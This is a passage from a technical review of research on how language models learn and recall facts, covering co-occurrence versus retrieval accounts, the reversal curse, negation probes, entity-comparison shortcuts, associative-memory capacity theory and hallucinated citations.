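| Questions on Wikipedia articles, chained | 30.9 | 33.0 |

The method helps, but much less than the Referencing text did. More training is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the researchers tried up to 20 passes for ordinary finetuning too. However, they don't report results for resetting the lower layers or a random set of layers instead, so it is hard to tell whether the gain comes from forgetting co-occurrence in particular or from disturbing the model and retraining it.

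#### Whether the two kinds of knowledge match the two accounts

Zhang and colleagues' distinction differs from the one between the association and retrieval accounts, because a model could have what they call co-occurrence knowledge and still retrieve specific facts. For example, a model that looks up objects by subject and relation could answer every direct question but fail the reversed ones, just as a phone book gives the number for each name but is little help in finding the name for a number.

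A model could also do well on these data by association alone. Each country has only one capital and each capital only one animal, so the model never needs the relation to choose between two cities or two animals. On the Referencing text, a model that ignored the word "capital" could find the listed city with the strongest link to Andoria and copy its color. It could also answer chained questions by following links from Andoria to Copperton to the lion.

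The experiment shows that the form of a text affects how flexibly a model can use a fact. It would test the two accounts if each country had a capital and a different largest city, and the training text stated both facts equally often.

### A stage at which the model knows the answers but not whose they are

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured how well models recall facts at different points in training. They trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, mostly using a small model with 44 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Each person has a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current location. A biography gives all six in random order, with a randomly chosen template for each. The researchers tested the model on each person using templates that did not appear in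 that person's training biographies, so memorizing a sentence was not enough.

Learning had three stages. In the first, which was very short, the model learned how common each answer is, for example what share of people were born in Shanghai. Its performance then stayed flat at the level of an ideal model that knows these shares but nothing about any individual. Zucchet and colleagues call this the "no knowledge" baseline. The loss (average prediction error) of such a model is the entropy of the answers,

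H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the share of people with value v. If there were 100 equally common birthplaces, for example, a model at this stage would be right about 1% of the time. Only in the third stage did the model learn who had which birthplace.

The length of the flat stage was almost proportional to the number of people. With twice as many people, each appears half as often, so the model takes about twice as long to train on each one the same number of times.

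The model changed during this stage even though its accuracy did not. Attention patterns determine which earlier words a model draws on. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model with the attention patterns of one that had already finished the flat stage, the flat stage disappeared. Patterns from the very start of training made learning slower than untrained patterns did, probably because at that point the model attended to the words for the attribute instead of the person's name.

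A model in the flat stage uses the relation and ignores the subject, so its wrong answers would be common objects of the right type, as in the example of the footballer and the six cities. If a large model is still at this stage for obscure people, it could make errors that look like co-occurrence bias even when the subject and the wrong answer have no strong link.

In the third stage, the model made a different kind of error. As soon as it began to learn about the people in its training text, it became overconfident about people it had never trained on and gave specific wrong answers about them. It can't have learned these answers from co-occurrence with their full names, which never appeared in the text, although parts of those names may have appeared in other names. A lookup that returns an answer for any name could explain these errors.

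Zucchet and colleagues also made some people appear more often than others in the training text. The probability of the i-th most common person was proportional to 1/i^α, so everyone was equally common at α = 0 and the differences grew as α rose. The flat stage was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people. This is probably because the model quickly learns from the people who appear often how to use a name to find an answer, and can then apply this to everyone. But rare people appear even less often as α rises, so the model learns their facts more slowly. How well a model learns a rare fact can therefore depend on the rest of the text as well as on how often the fact appears.

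### Varied wording and varied explanations

Varied wording can greatly improve recall, as an earlier experiment with the same type of biography showed. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on biographies of invented people and then finetuned them to answer questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" The models answered 9.7% of questions correctly when the training text had one biography per person, and 96.6% when it had five per person, with different wording and the sentences shuffled.

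When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions and answers into the original training text, however, accuracy on the single-biography data was over 85%. They compare this to studying to pass a test, because the model learns the facts from questions first. As with the Referencing text, the model may benefit from having to use facts during training rather than only completing sentences that state them.

The high score with varied biographies also counts against the strictest form of the association account. If two of the six attributes are cities, as in Zucchet and colleagues' version, each biography names both cities with the person. A model that ignored the relation would give the same city for both questions, so it could get at most half of them right unless the two cities were the same. But an average of 96.6% over six attributes means an average of at least 89.8% over any two, so a model with that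 score must use the relation, at least on this simple data. The biographies only state facts and have no passing mentions, so the result doesn't show what happens when some other city appears with the person much more often.

Chang and colleagues found a smaller benefit from paraphrases. Repeating the same passage raised the log probability more at first than paraphrasing it did, but the model forgot it faster, and the two methods had reached a similar level by the end of the measurement. The difference in forgetting was inconsistent. For a checkpoint trained on 500 billion tokens, the rate of forgetting on paraphrased test sentences was 0.25 after identical repeats and 0.23 after paraphrases. At 1.5 trillion tokens, both rates were 0.21.

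Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, suggest that batch size explains why these studies disagree. They continued training OLMo 2 models on new documents. With small batches, verbatim repetition helped for about 20 exposures and then made the model worse at questions that require inference, while paraphrases kept helping for about 40 exposures. Large batches, which contain more unrelated text per update, prevented the decline even without paraphrases. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 sequences, while Chang and colleagues used 2,048. Batch size probably explains part of the disagreement, but the studies also differ in other ways. For example, Allen-Zhu and Li trained on biographies from the start, whereas Chang and colleagues added facts to a model already trained on a great deal of ordinary text.

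Lee and colleagues' main experiment compares paraphrases of 36 documents with "auxiliary views", which explain the same material in a different form. The documents are computer science papers, legal opinions and medical case reports published after OLMo 2's training text was collected. GPT-5-mini rewrote each one as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. Every version of the experiment used the same number of tokens about the documents. The table shows accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model when training continued with its original settings and a batch size of 1,024.

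| Added text | Questions on stated facts | Questions that require inference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The auxiliary views contained the exact answers less often than the original documents or the paraphrases did, yet they led to higher accuracy. This is good evidence that recall does not depend only on how often the answer appears. The effect was small or absent in the 1-billion-parameter model and grew with model size. It did not require a strong model to write the new text.

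This is limited evidence about simple entity facts, for two reasons. First, the questions were multiple choice, so a better general understanding of a document could help a model rule out wrong options. When the model had to complete a sentence with the exact phrase, training on auxiliary views alone worked less well than repeating the originals. Second, Lee and colleagues chose complex material because they think wording matters less for isolated facts. A blog post usually has much less to explain about where someone was born than about why a legal argument works.

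### Correct and false answers in equal numbers

Making correct and false answers equally common is a more direct test of whether only counts matter. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appear twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the two solutions equal probability.

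The usual way to measure a preference is to compare the correct solution with one wrong solution, but this is misleading when many errors are possible. If a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but can't predict which of 12 errors will appear, it may give 50% to the correct solution and about 4% to each wrong one. The correct solution then wins every comparison without any real preference for it. Krestnikov therefore adds up all the errors that the program generating the problems could produce:

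correct share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible errors]

With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters had a correct share of 59.0%, compared with the 50% expected from frequency alone. Comparing the correct solution only with the error in the text would have given a share of 77.6%. Three smaller models showed no preference on the main dataset. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, trained on a related dataset, had correct shares of about 55% to 57%.

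The preference disappeared when the errors followed a consistent false rule. In the main dataset, the correct share was then between 43.5% and 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. Frequency had a strong effect here. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, in 90%. (One consistent rule of a different design did lose slightly to the correct one, for reasons that are unclear.)

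A model can assign different probabilities to two answers that appear equally often in its training text. Correct solutions to mathematical problems follow the same rules, so learning one helps a model learn the next, while random errors have no such pattern. This probably matters little for most facts about entities. Learning the capitals of other countries does not help a model learn that Canada's is Ottawa and not Toronto. Related facts, such as the location of Canada's parliament, may help a little, but a model mostly has to learn each capital separately.

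Krestnikov's test closest to entity facts used Wikipedia paragraphs. In half of the training text, he replaced names consistently, for example changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". The models preferred the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, so they showed no preference for the truth. He also replaced each name at random, but drew no conclusion from that version because it has too many possible errors to add up. A false claim about a person or place may therefore be about as easy to learn as the truth if the training text repeats it consistently, and which one the model gives may depend largely on how often each appears.

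## Tests that change the question and keep the entities

The co-occurrence count for Canada and Ottawa, meaning the number of documents that name both, does not depend on which relation a question asks about, which of the two names it starts from, or whether it contains the word "not". If a model's answer changes between two such questions, the count can't explain the change. If the right answer changes but the model's answer doesn't, the model may be relying on the link between the two names. Other statistics can still differ between the questions, such as how often a city appears near the word "capital".

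### One subject, two relations

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) tests a model on the capital and the largest city of 22 countries where the two differ. A model that ranked cities by their co-occurrence with the country would name the same city for both questions, so it could get at most 22 of the 44 answers right. The tested model got all 44 right.

The study includes only countries for which the model answers both questions correctly, so this result is not an accuracy rate. It shows that a model can distinguish the two relations for at least some countries, which refutes the strict association account for those countries. It does not rule out the looser account, which adds up an object's links with the subject and with the relation, because countries don't share cities, so the data contain no crossed pairs like Ann and Bea.

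The study also pairs two relations for 24 athletes, the sport each one plays and the position they play. This is a weaker test of relation sensitivity because the two relations have different types of answers. A model could avoid answering "basketball" to a question about position without using any information specific to the athlete.

One could connect such tests to frequency by asking for both the capital and the largest city of every country where the two differ, whether or not the model can recall them, and recording how often each city co-occurs with the country. If the model ranks answers by these counts, then when it gives one city in place of the other, it should usually give the one with the higher count.

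A model can also pass a relation test by guessing from a name. Suppose it has stored no facts about Enrico Fermi but links his name with Italy. It could still correctly answer "Rome" for his birthplace, "Italian" for his native language and "Italy" for his country of birth. Asking the same questions about an invented person with a similar name would help detect such guessing, since no training text states that person's birthplace. If the model gives the same answers, the name alone is enough to produce them.

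### Learning a fact in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities. The name always came first in one group of 30 facts, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description always came first in another group of 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the name and description in the same order. They then asked the model questions that started from either the name or the description.

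| Order in training | Accuracy, same order | Accuracy, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

For the name-first facts, they also checked whether the model gave the correct name a higher probability than a random name from the finetuning data. They found no detectable difference.

Each description belongs to only one person, so ranking the names by joint count, co-occurrence share or pointwise mutual information would pick the right one every time. The model almost never picked it, which is strong evidence against pure co-occurrence. Models can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, so an inability to reverse statements doesn't explain the failure.

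Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. They asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered 79% of the questions correctly, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33% of these pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as success. Some of this drop comes from testing only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. A model that succeeded at random on 60% of questions in each direction would score 100% on pairs chosen this way when asked for the parent, and 60% when asked for the child.

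GPT-4 named Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, when given his name, but failed to name him as her son when given hers. As with the married couples in the corpus studies, the co-occurrence share would predict the opposite, since most documents that name Pfeiffer probably also name Cruise, while very few documents about Cruise name her.

In ordinary training text, the gap shrinks as the less famous person becomes better known. He and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B about siblings in both orders, with one sibling mentioned at least 100,000 times. Putting the famous sibling first raised recognition by 11.1 percentage points when the other had at most 1,000 mentions, by 4.8 points at 1,000 to 10,000 mentions, and by 0.7 points at 10,000 to 100,000. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) use Zipf's law to explain why the problem persists even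 after trillions of training tokens. Under this law, a few words or names are very common and most are rare, so a rare fact may appear in only one order, however large the corpus.

The results for places that share a border are slight evidence against the possibility that the model just answers yes more readily after a famous name. The model recognized 14.7% of 12,718 borders between famous and obscure places when the famous place came first, and 14.1% when it came second. This difference is not significant, and such a tendency should have produced a larger one.

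#### Order or relation

Reversing a question often changes the relation as well as the order of the entities. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" is not always a valid reversal of "A is B". For example, "Ann is the mother of Bea" implies that Bea is Ann's child, not that Bea is Ann's mother. A model could therefore fail the reversed question because it has not learned the inverse relation.

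Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated the two by training small models from scratch on text about invented people. For most people, the text gave each relationship both ways, as in "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". For the test cases, it gave only one of these sentences. If that sentence was "A is the father of B", the researchers could ask two kinds of question:

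- "Who is the son of A?" changes the relation but keeps the order, since A comes before B.
- "Who is the father of B?" keeps the relation but reverses the order.

With text generated from 2,000 training samples, accuracy peaked above 95% on the first kind of question and at about 50% on the second. Order therefore mattered much more than the change of relation. Facts about people's jobs appeared in both orders in training, and the models answered questions about them almost equally well in either direction.

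The models could have scored high without understanding the word "son". If A comes before only one person in the text, a model could ignore the relation and name that person. Zhu and colleagues also tested whether models could complete "A is the father of B. B is the son of" with names they had never trained on, and accuracy reached 95% with 10,000 training samples. But the prompt contains only two names, so a model could answer correctly by copying the one that isn't B. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts are possible.

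#### What training in both directions adds

Researchers have reduced the reversal problem by changing how they train models. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each text both forward and backward, keeping the words inside entity names in their normal order. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that a finetuning method called BICO raised a Llama model's accuracy by about 70 points on questions that start from the name. Both results suggest that part of the cause is the usual training objective of predicting the next word from the words before it.

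Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to restore hidden words, then asked about facts in reverse order, which the models had not seen for those facts. On invented celebrities, BERT-large scored 86.4% and Gemma 3 4B scored 45.0%, while ordinary next-word training gave scores near zero. When the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to 0% on all three data sets where they could run this test. The models could produce a name from a description only if they had been trained to predict names from descriptions.

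Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal states for a fact and its reverse. The states were far apart, and a linear classifier could not reliably distinguish the difference between a fact and its reverse from the difference between a fact and some other facts. They interpret this as evidence that the models store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries. But they measured distances for only 20 facts, and the entries could still be connected nonlinearly.

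This matters for the corpus studies because their document counts combine both orders. If 100 documents state a fact with the subject first and none state it with the object first, the count is 100 for questions in either direction. But the model has been trained directly only to predict the object from the subject.

#### Why one-way recall fits both accounts

A model that relied on counts of how often one name follows another would also fail on reversed questions, because those counts depend on order. Berglund and colleagues' results therefore rule out association by undirected counts, but not association in general. Each name in their data has only one description, so a model can answer every question in the training order without using the relation.

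A retrieval mechanism could also work in only one direction, like a phone book that lists numbers only by name. Allen-Zhu and Li's models answered questions about invented people so accurately that they must have used the relation. Berglund and colleagues note that Allen-Zhu and Li also found the reversal problem, so a model can probably use the relation and still recall facts in only one direction.

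Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, give more detail about how recall depends on direction. They finetuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on the invented celebrities, then asked questions with and without four answer options. For questions without options, the score measures how many words of the correct answer appear in the response. The table shows the range across the six models.

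| Order in training | Question gives | Without options | With four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Description | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Name | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |
| Description first | Description | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

After name-first training, the models could pick the right name from a list but not produce it. They may have started from each listed name and checked whether its description matched the question. After description-first training, they could usually produce the right name but did no better than chance at picking it from four options.

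Lin and colleagues suggest that the models try to recall facts starting from names, even when the question gives a description that would work better. When they asked four of the models to write a relevant fact before answering, the subject of that fact was a name in 70.5% to 100% of cases. They also considered whether the models simply chose the option that co-occurred with the description. This could explain the scores after name-first training but not the chance scores after description-first training, because names and descriptions co-occur just as consistently in both sets of training data.

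### Negated questions and misleading words

Adding "not" to a question keeps the entities but changes the correct answers. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) tested BERT and other models of the time on negated versions of the LAMA prompts. The models often gave the same answer to "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___". BERT handled negation best but still failed on most of the negated prompts.

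This is weak evidence for association because a model could use the rest of the relation and ignore only the negation, as with the negated prompts about Paris.

The study also put a misleading word before the prompt, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", and found that this easily disrupted the models' answers. The added word does not change how often "birds" and "fly" co-occur in the training text, so the subject-object count can't explain the disruption. The disruption also doesn't show that the model lacks the fact, because a tendency to repeat words from the prompt could override a correctly recalled fact.

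Llama 2 and Mistral also had trouble with "not" in the knowledge-overshadowing experiments. But those experiments used small sets of invented facts, so they provide little evidence of how often a current model would overlook "not" in an ordinary question.

### Comparing two entities during training

A question such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" names both possible answers. The number of documents that name both countries can't favor either one, but the model may still prefer the country that appears more often in its training text. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, tracked this preference through training. They used nine comparison tasks about countries, US states, universities, films and people and asked each question in both directions, for example which country is larger and which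 is smaller.

At each checkpoint, they fitted a simple model (a logistic regression) to predict the language model's choice from three things:

log odds of choosing the first entity = b + w₁ log(n₁ / n₂) + w₂ log(v₁ / v₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of times the entities have appeared in training so far, and v₁ and v₂ are their true values, such as their areas. Every pair appears in both orders, so the constant b captures a preference for the entity in one position in the question. The researchers measured the importance of each part by removing it and recording how much worse the regression predicted the language model's choices. They also tried the number of times the two entities co-occur as a predictor, but frequency, position and true value were enough for the best fit.

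The first experiment used models with 163 million parameters, trained on about a billion tokens of ordinary text and artificial comparison sentences. Frequency was the most important predictor of the models' choices early on, peaking at step 200 and fading by step 1,000. The share of comparison sentences in the training text determined what replaced it. With none, or with 0.01%, the models settled into choosing by position. With 0.1%, they chose by position for a time before the true values became important, at around step 2,500. With 1%, they moved straight from frequency to the true values.

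These experiments are good evidence that the distribution of names in the text causes the early preference. When Chan and colleagues selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, frequency mattered much less and the models learned the task sooner. Selecting the text this way also changed its topics, which may have contributed. In ordinary text, larger countries tend to appear more often (the correlation between the logarithms of mentions and area is 0.62), so choosing the more frequent country often gives the right answer.

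The researchers then analyzed OLMo 2 models trained without the artificial sentences. In the country-area task, models of all four sizes first showed a preference based on frequency, then one based on position. The true values became important only in the two larger models, after about 400 billion training tokens for the 32-billion-parameter model and about a trillion for the 13-billion-parameter model.

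| OLMo 2 model | First public checkpoint | About 400 billion tokens | About 1 trillion tokens | End of main training stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 59.8% | 50.5% | 45.9% | 60.9% |
| 7 billion | 65.1% | 64.2% | 62.3% | 64.7% |
| 13 billion | 66.7% | 61.9% | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| 32 billion | 56.4% | 73.1% | 79.8% | 84.5% |

These accuracies appear to be for country area, because the final figure for the largest model matches a separate breakdown of its answers on that task. That model chose the larger country in both orders for 78.1% of pairs. For another 12.8%, its answer changed with the order, so it was right half the time. That gives 78.1% + 6.4% = 84.5%. The 7-billion-parameter model had almost the same accuracy at the beginning and end, although the main influence on its choices had changed from frequency to position.

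At the first checkpoint, frequency was the most important predictor for the largest model in 15 of 18 cases, which covered nine tasks in both directions. These included eight of the nine questions that ask for the smaller value, where the more frequent entity is usually wrong. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was not yet using the question. However, the importance of frequency does not by itself show whether the model preferred the more or less frequent entity. If the model switched to the less frequent one when asked for the smaller value, it was already using the question.

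The model could have achieved its later success with true values without looking up two areas. In one small-model experiment, the researchers left 20% of country pairs out of the comparison sentences, and the true values became about as important for those pairs as for the others. So the model had not just memorized the comparisons, but it could have learned a rough size ranking from the remaining 80%.

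Fully trained models still use some of these shortcuts. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare rivers, mountains, cities and other entities, and separately asked for each entity's numerical value. Comparing the values the models gave would have produced the right answer substantially more often than the models' direct answers did.

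To separate the influences on the direct answers, Lehmann and colleagues selected pairs in which popularity, order, word association and the model's own numbers matched the right answer equally often and independently of one another. Order had the largest effect. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct entity was in the position the model tended to choose. Models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the correct entity was the more popular one, and about 1.05 to 1.15 times as likely when it was more strongly associated with words such as "longest". The researchers estimated this association from word embeddings, which summarize patterns of co-occurrence, instead of counting documents.

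The models' own numbers mattered more as model size increased, and the largest models were about 1.5 times as likely to be right when those numbers were in the right order. Asking models to reason step by step also made them use the numbers more. An answer that contradicts the model's own numbers is better evidence of a harmful shortcut than most errors in factual recall, because the model could supply the information it needed. But the task requires finding two values and comparing them, so the same model might rely less on shortcuts when it has to recall only one fact.

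## What theory predicts for rare facts

A mechanism that looks up specific facts can also fail mainly on rare ones. Researchers have shown this mathematically for simple memories that store many facts in the same numbers, so the facts interfere with each other. These memories are far simpler than a language model, but the results suggest which frequency effects to expect even if the retrieval account is correct.

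### Signal and interference in an associative memory

An associative memory stores input-output pairs in one matrix. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) uses such a memory as a rough model of a language model's inner layers.

1. Each input x has a vector e(x) of d numbers, and each possible output y has a vector u(y) of the same length. For a fact, the input can stand for the subject and relation together, and the output for the object.
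2. To store a fact, one multiplies every number in the object's vector by every number in the input's vector, which gives a d × d matrix. The memory W is the sum of these matrices, each with a weight q(x).
3. To recall a fact, one multiplies W by e(x) and takes the dot product of the result with each u(y). The output with the highest score is the answer.

If f(x) is the right object for input x, the score of an output y is

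score(y) = Σ over stored inputs x′ of q(x′) × [u(y) · u(f(x′))] × [e(x′) · e(x)]

The term for the fact being recalled is the signal, and the terms for all the other facts are interference. If all the input vectors were perpendicular, there would be no interference. But a d-dimensional space can hold only d perpendicular vectors, so some input vectors must overlap when a memory stores more than d facts.

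In an invented memory with d = 2 and two facts, the input "capital of Canada" has the vector (1, 0) and a weight of 5, because the fact is common. The input "capital of Palau" has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and a weight of 1. Ottawa has the vector (1, 0), and Ngerulmud, the capital of Palau, has the vector (0, 1). The rows of W are then (5, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying W by the input for Canada gives Ottawa a score of 5 and Ngerulmud 0.6, so the memory returns the correct capital. Multiplying W by the input for Palau gives Ottawa 5 × 0.6 = 3 and Ngerulmud 1, so the memory wrongly returns Ottawa as the capital of Palau.

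This error does not depend on how often Palau and Ottawa appear together. The memory would return Ngerulmud if its weight were above 3, or if the two inputs overlapped by less than 0.2 instead of 0.6. The overlap between two random vectors is typically about 1/√d, so a larger memory has less interference. More training on a rare fact and a larger model therefore both improve recall, as the corpus studies found.

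Cabannes and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, recall fails when q(x) is smaller than √(Q/d), where Q is the largest sum of squared weights for any one output. If London is the answer to 400 stored facts with a weight of 1 each, and d is 100, the interference from London is around √(400/100) = 2, enough to overwhelm a fact with a weight of 1. A failed lookup will therefore tend to return a common object. If the input vectors are random, which common object it returns depends on how the vectors happen to overlap, not on any link with the subject.

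### Which facts a limited memory should keep

Cabannes and colleagues compared several ways to choose the weights, assuming that the x-th most common fact has probability proportional to 1/x^α. Equal weights for all facts work only while the memory has enough room. Weights proportional to frequency preserve the common facts, but the error rate falls slowly, in proportion to d^(−(α−1)/2α). Storing only about the d most frequent facts, with equal weights, makes the error rate fall in proportion to d^(−(α−1)), the best possible rate for this kind of memory.

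With α = 2, making d 16 times larger halves the error rate if the weights follow frequency, but divides it by 16 if the memory stores only the most frequent facts. A memory that makes as few errors as possible therefore leaves out the rare facts.

Training does not always find the best weights. A single update on a very large batch gives weights proportional to frequency. In small simulations, a low learning rate failed to store rare facts, while a high one stored them but tended to overwrite others. Small batches and the Adam training method also made better use of the memory. The strength of a frequency effect can depend on training settings as well as on the text.

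Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove a limit that applies to any memory, whether it is a table of specific facts or a collection of loose associations. They assume that the facts are random, so that knowing one doesn't help predict another, and that each has M equally likely answers. Under these assumptions, the average loss of a memory with B bits cannot fall much below what it would be if the memory stored the B / log₂ M most frequent facts and guessed the rest. With 1,024 possible answers, each fact takes 10 bits, so a million bits can store 100,000 facts.

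With enough room, however, a memory can recall every fact, however rare. Nichani and colleagues show that a d × d matrix can store a number of facts roughly proportional to its d² parameters, provided that each input has a different output. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculate the exact limit for large d. The largest number of facts, p, satisfies

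p ln p / d² = 1/2

This gives about 46,500 facts for a matrix with d = 1,000. Choosing one of p outputs takes log₂ p bits, so the limit is 1 / (2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits per parameter. The best matrix, unlike a simple weighted sum of the facts, raises the score of each right answer just above the highest score that the competing outputs are likely to reach by chance.

If a memory below this limit still fails on rare facts, the cause must be how it learned them, not a lack of capacity.

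### Bits per parameter and the number of exposures

Allen-Zhu and Li measured the capacity of working language models in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people and calculated the minimum number of bits a model would need to be as accurate as it was. One person's details come to about 48 bits, including 16 for the birth date. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, but only about 1 bit after 100 times. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter by Morris and colleagues.

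At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. When large models fail on rare facts, the cause may therefore more often be too few exposures in training than a lack of capacity.

The effect of a given number of exposures can also depend on the rest of the training data. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with seven times as much "junk" text, the models' capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. Putting a special token at the start of every useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of 2. The main experiments give every fact the same number of exposures, so they show what happens when all facts are rare but provide only indirect evidence about a rare fact among common ones.

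Li tested capacity with 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. Li models accuracy at each level as an S-shaped curve that rises with model size, and the curves for more obscure levels rise at larger sizes. The average of seven such curves is nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of model size, which may also explain the straight line for BLOOM. Model size explained 91% of the variance in accuracy across 93 open models. But Li had removed questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which makes a close fit more likely.

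Li found no detectable improvement over time among 100 open models with known release dates, after accounting for model size. If this holds up, larger training texts and better methods have improved recall of obscure facts less than growth in model size has.

### Learning the relation before the subject

Nichani and colleagues also studied the order in which a model learns. In their task, each prompt contains one subject and one relation among irrelevant tokens, and the model has to produce the object. They prove that a simplified one-layer model goes through a stage in which it predicts objects according to how common they are for the relation, regardless of the subject. For example, it would answer a question about the capital of France with the capital of a random country.

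The proof assumes that there are many more subjects than relations. Each relation then appears in far more prompts than each subject, so the model learns what a relation implies sooner than what a subject implies. In a simulation with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 possible objects for each relation, the loss started near ln 32 (3.47), the loss from guessing among all 32 objects. It levelled off near ln 8 (2.08), the loss from guessing among the 8 objects that suit the relation, and then fell to zero. The theorem would require at least 128 subjects here, so this plateau seems to occur more widely than the proof covers. A model with standard attention behaved similarly.

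This matches the flat stage that Zucchet and colleagues observed in larger models. Nichani and colleagues note that the stage may look different when subjects do not greatly outnumber relations. By the same reasoning, although the theorem does not cover this case, a model might learn about a very famous subject before it learns a rare relation, and answer with an object that fits the subject but not the relation.

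### Model size and topic frequency in "Predictable Confabulations"

Smith and colleagues applied the idea of signal and interference to existing models. They asked each of 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from "energy", with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex database, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. An automated service checked the references against publication databases. (Smith co-founded this service, but when tested against human reviewers, it agreed with 94% of their ratings and never accepted an invented reference as real.) Each reference received a quality score between 0 and 1 for its accuracy and relevance.

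The main analysis covers 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Smith and colleagues fitted the formula

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

P is the number of parameters, apparently in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic. The formula explains 60% of the variance across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Model size alone accounts for 42 percentage points of that, and topic frequency adds the other 18. The formula predicts the following scores.

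| Model size | Topic with 1,000 works | Topic with 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.51 | 0.81 |

A tenfold increase in model size raises the predicted score as much as a 1,650-fold increase in the number of works. Even large models do worse on narrow topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the dropout topic, although their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion.

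The number of works on a topic is a poor substitute for a co-occurrence count because it does not measure how often a particular subject and object appear together, or how often any one reference appears in the training text. A topic with more works also has more references to remember. And because the models chose which references to list, having more famous papers available on a broad topic could raise their scores even if they recalled the average paper no better.

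A separate analysis uses citation counts, which are a closer measure of how often individual facts appear. Larger models recalled less cited papers: among correctly recalled references, the median number of citations was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the base version with 405 billion. However, a citation usually gives the author, title and year together, so nearly every co-occurrence also states the fact, and the result can't show whether recall depends on repeated statements of the fact or on co-occurrence alone.

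Smith and colleagues say their theory is meant to motivate the formula, not derive it. The theory relies on three power-law assumptions that they could not check separately. The data are consistent with an S-shaped curve but don't rule out other shapes.

The smallest models often defaulted to common answers. Eight of the nine references that Llama 3.2 1B gave for political science were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years of publication. Qwen3 8B listed a first author called Smith for every topic.

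### Facts seen once and guesses from frequency

A language model with unlimited storage would still make some errors, because its training text does not contain every fact. Kalai and Vempala (2024) use the facts that appear exactly once in that text to estimate how many errors would remain. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites Kalai and Vempala's work among formal accounts of the statistical limits on models.

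The argument builds on the Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics. Suppose a text contains T statements of facts, drawn independently, and that each fact has a probability p. Then

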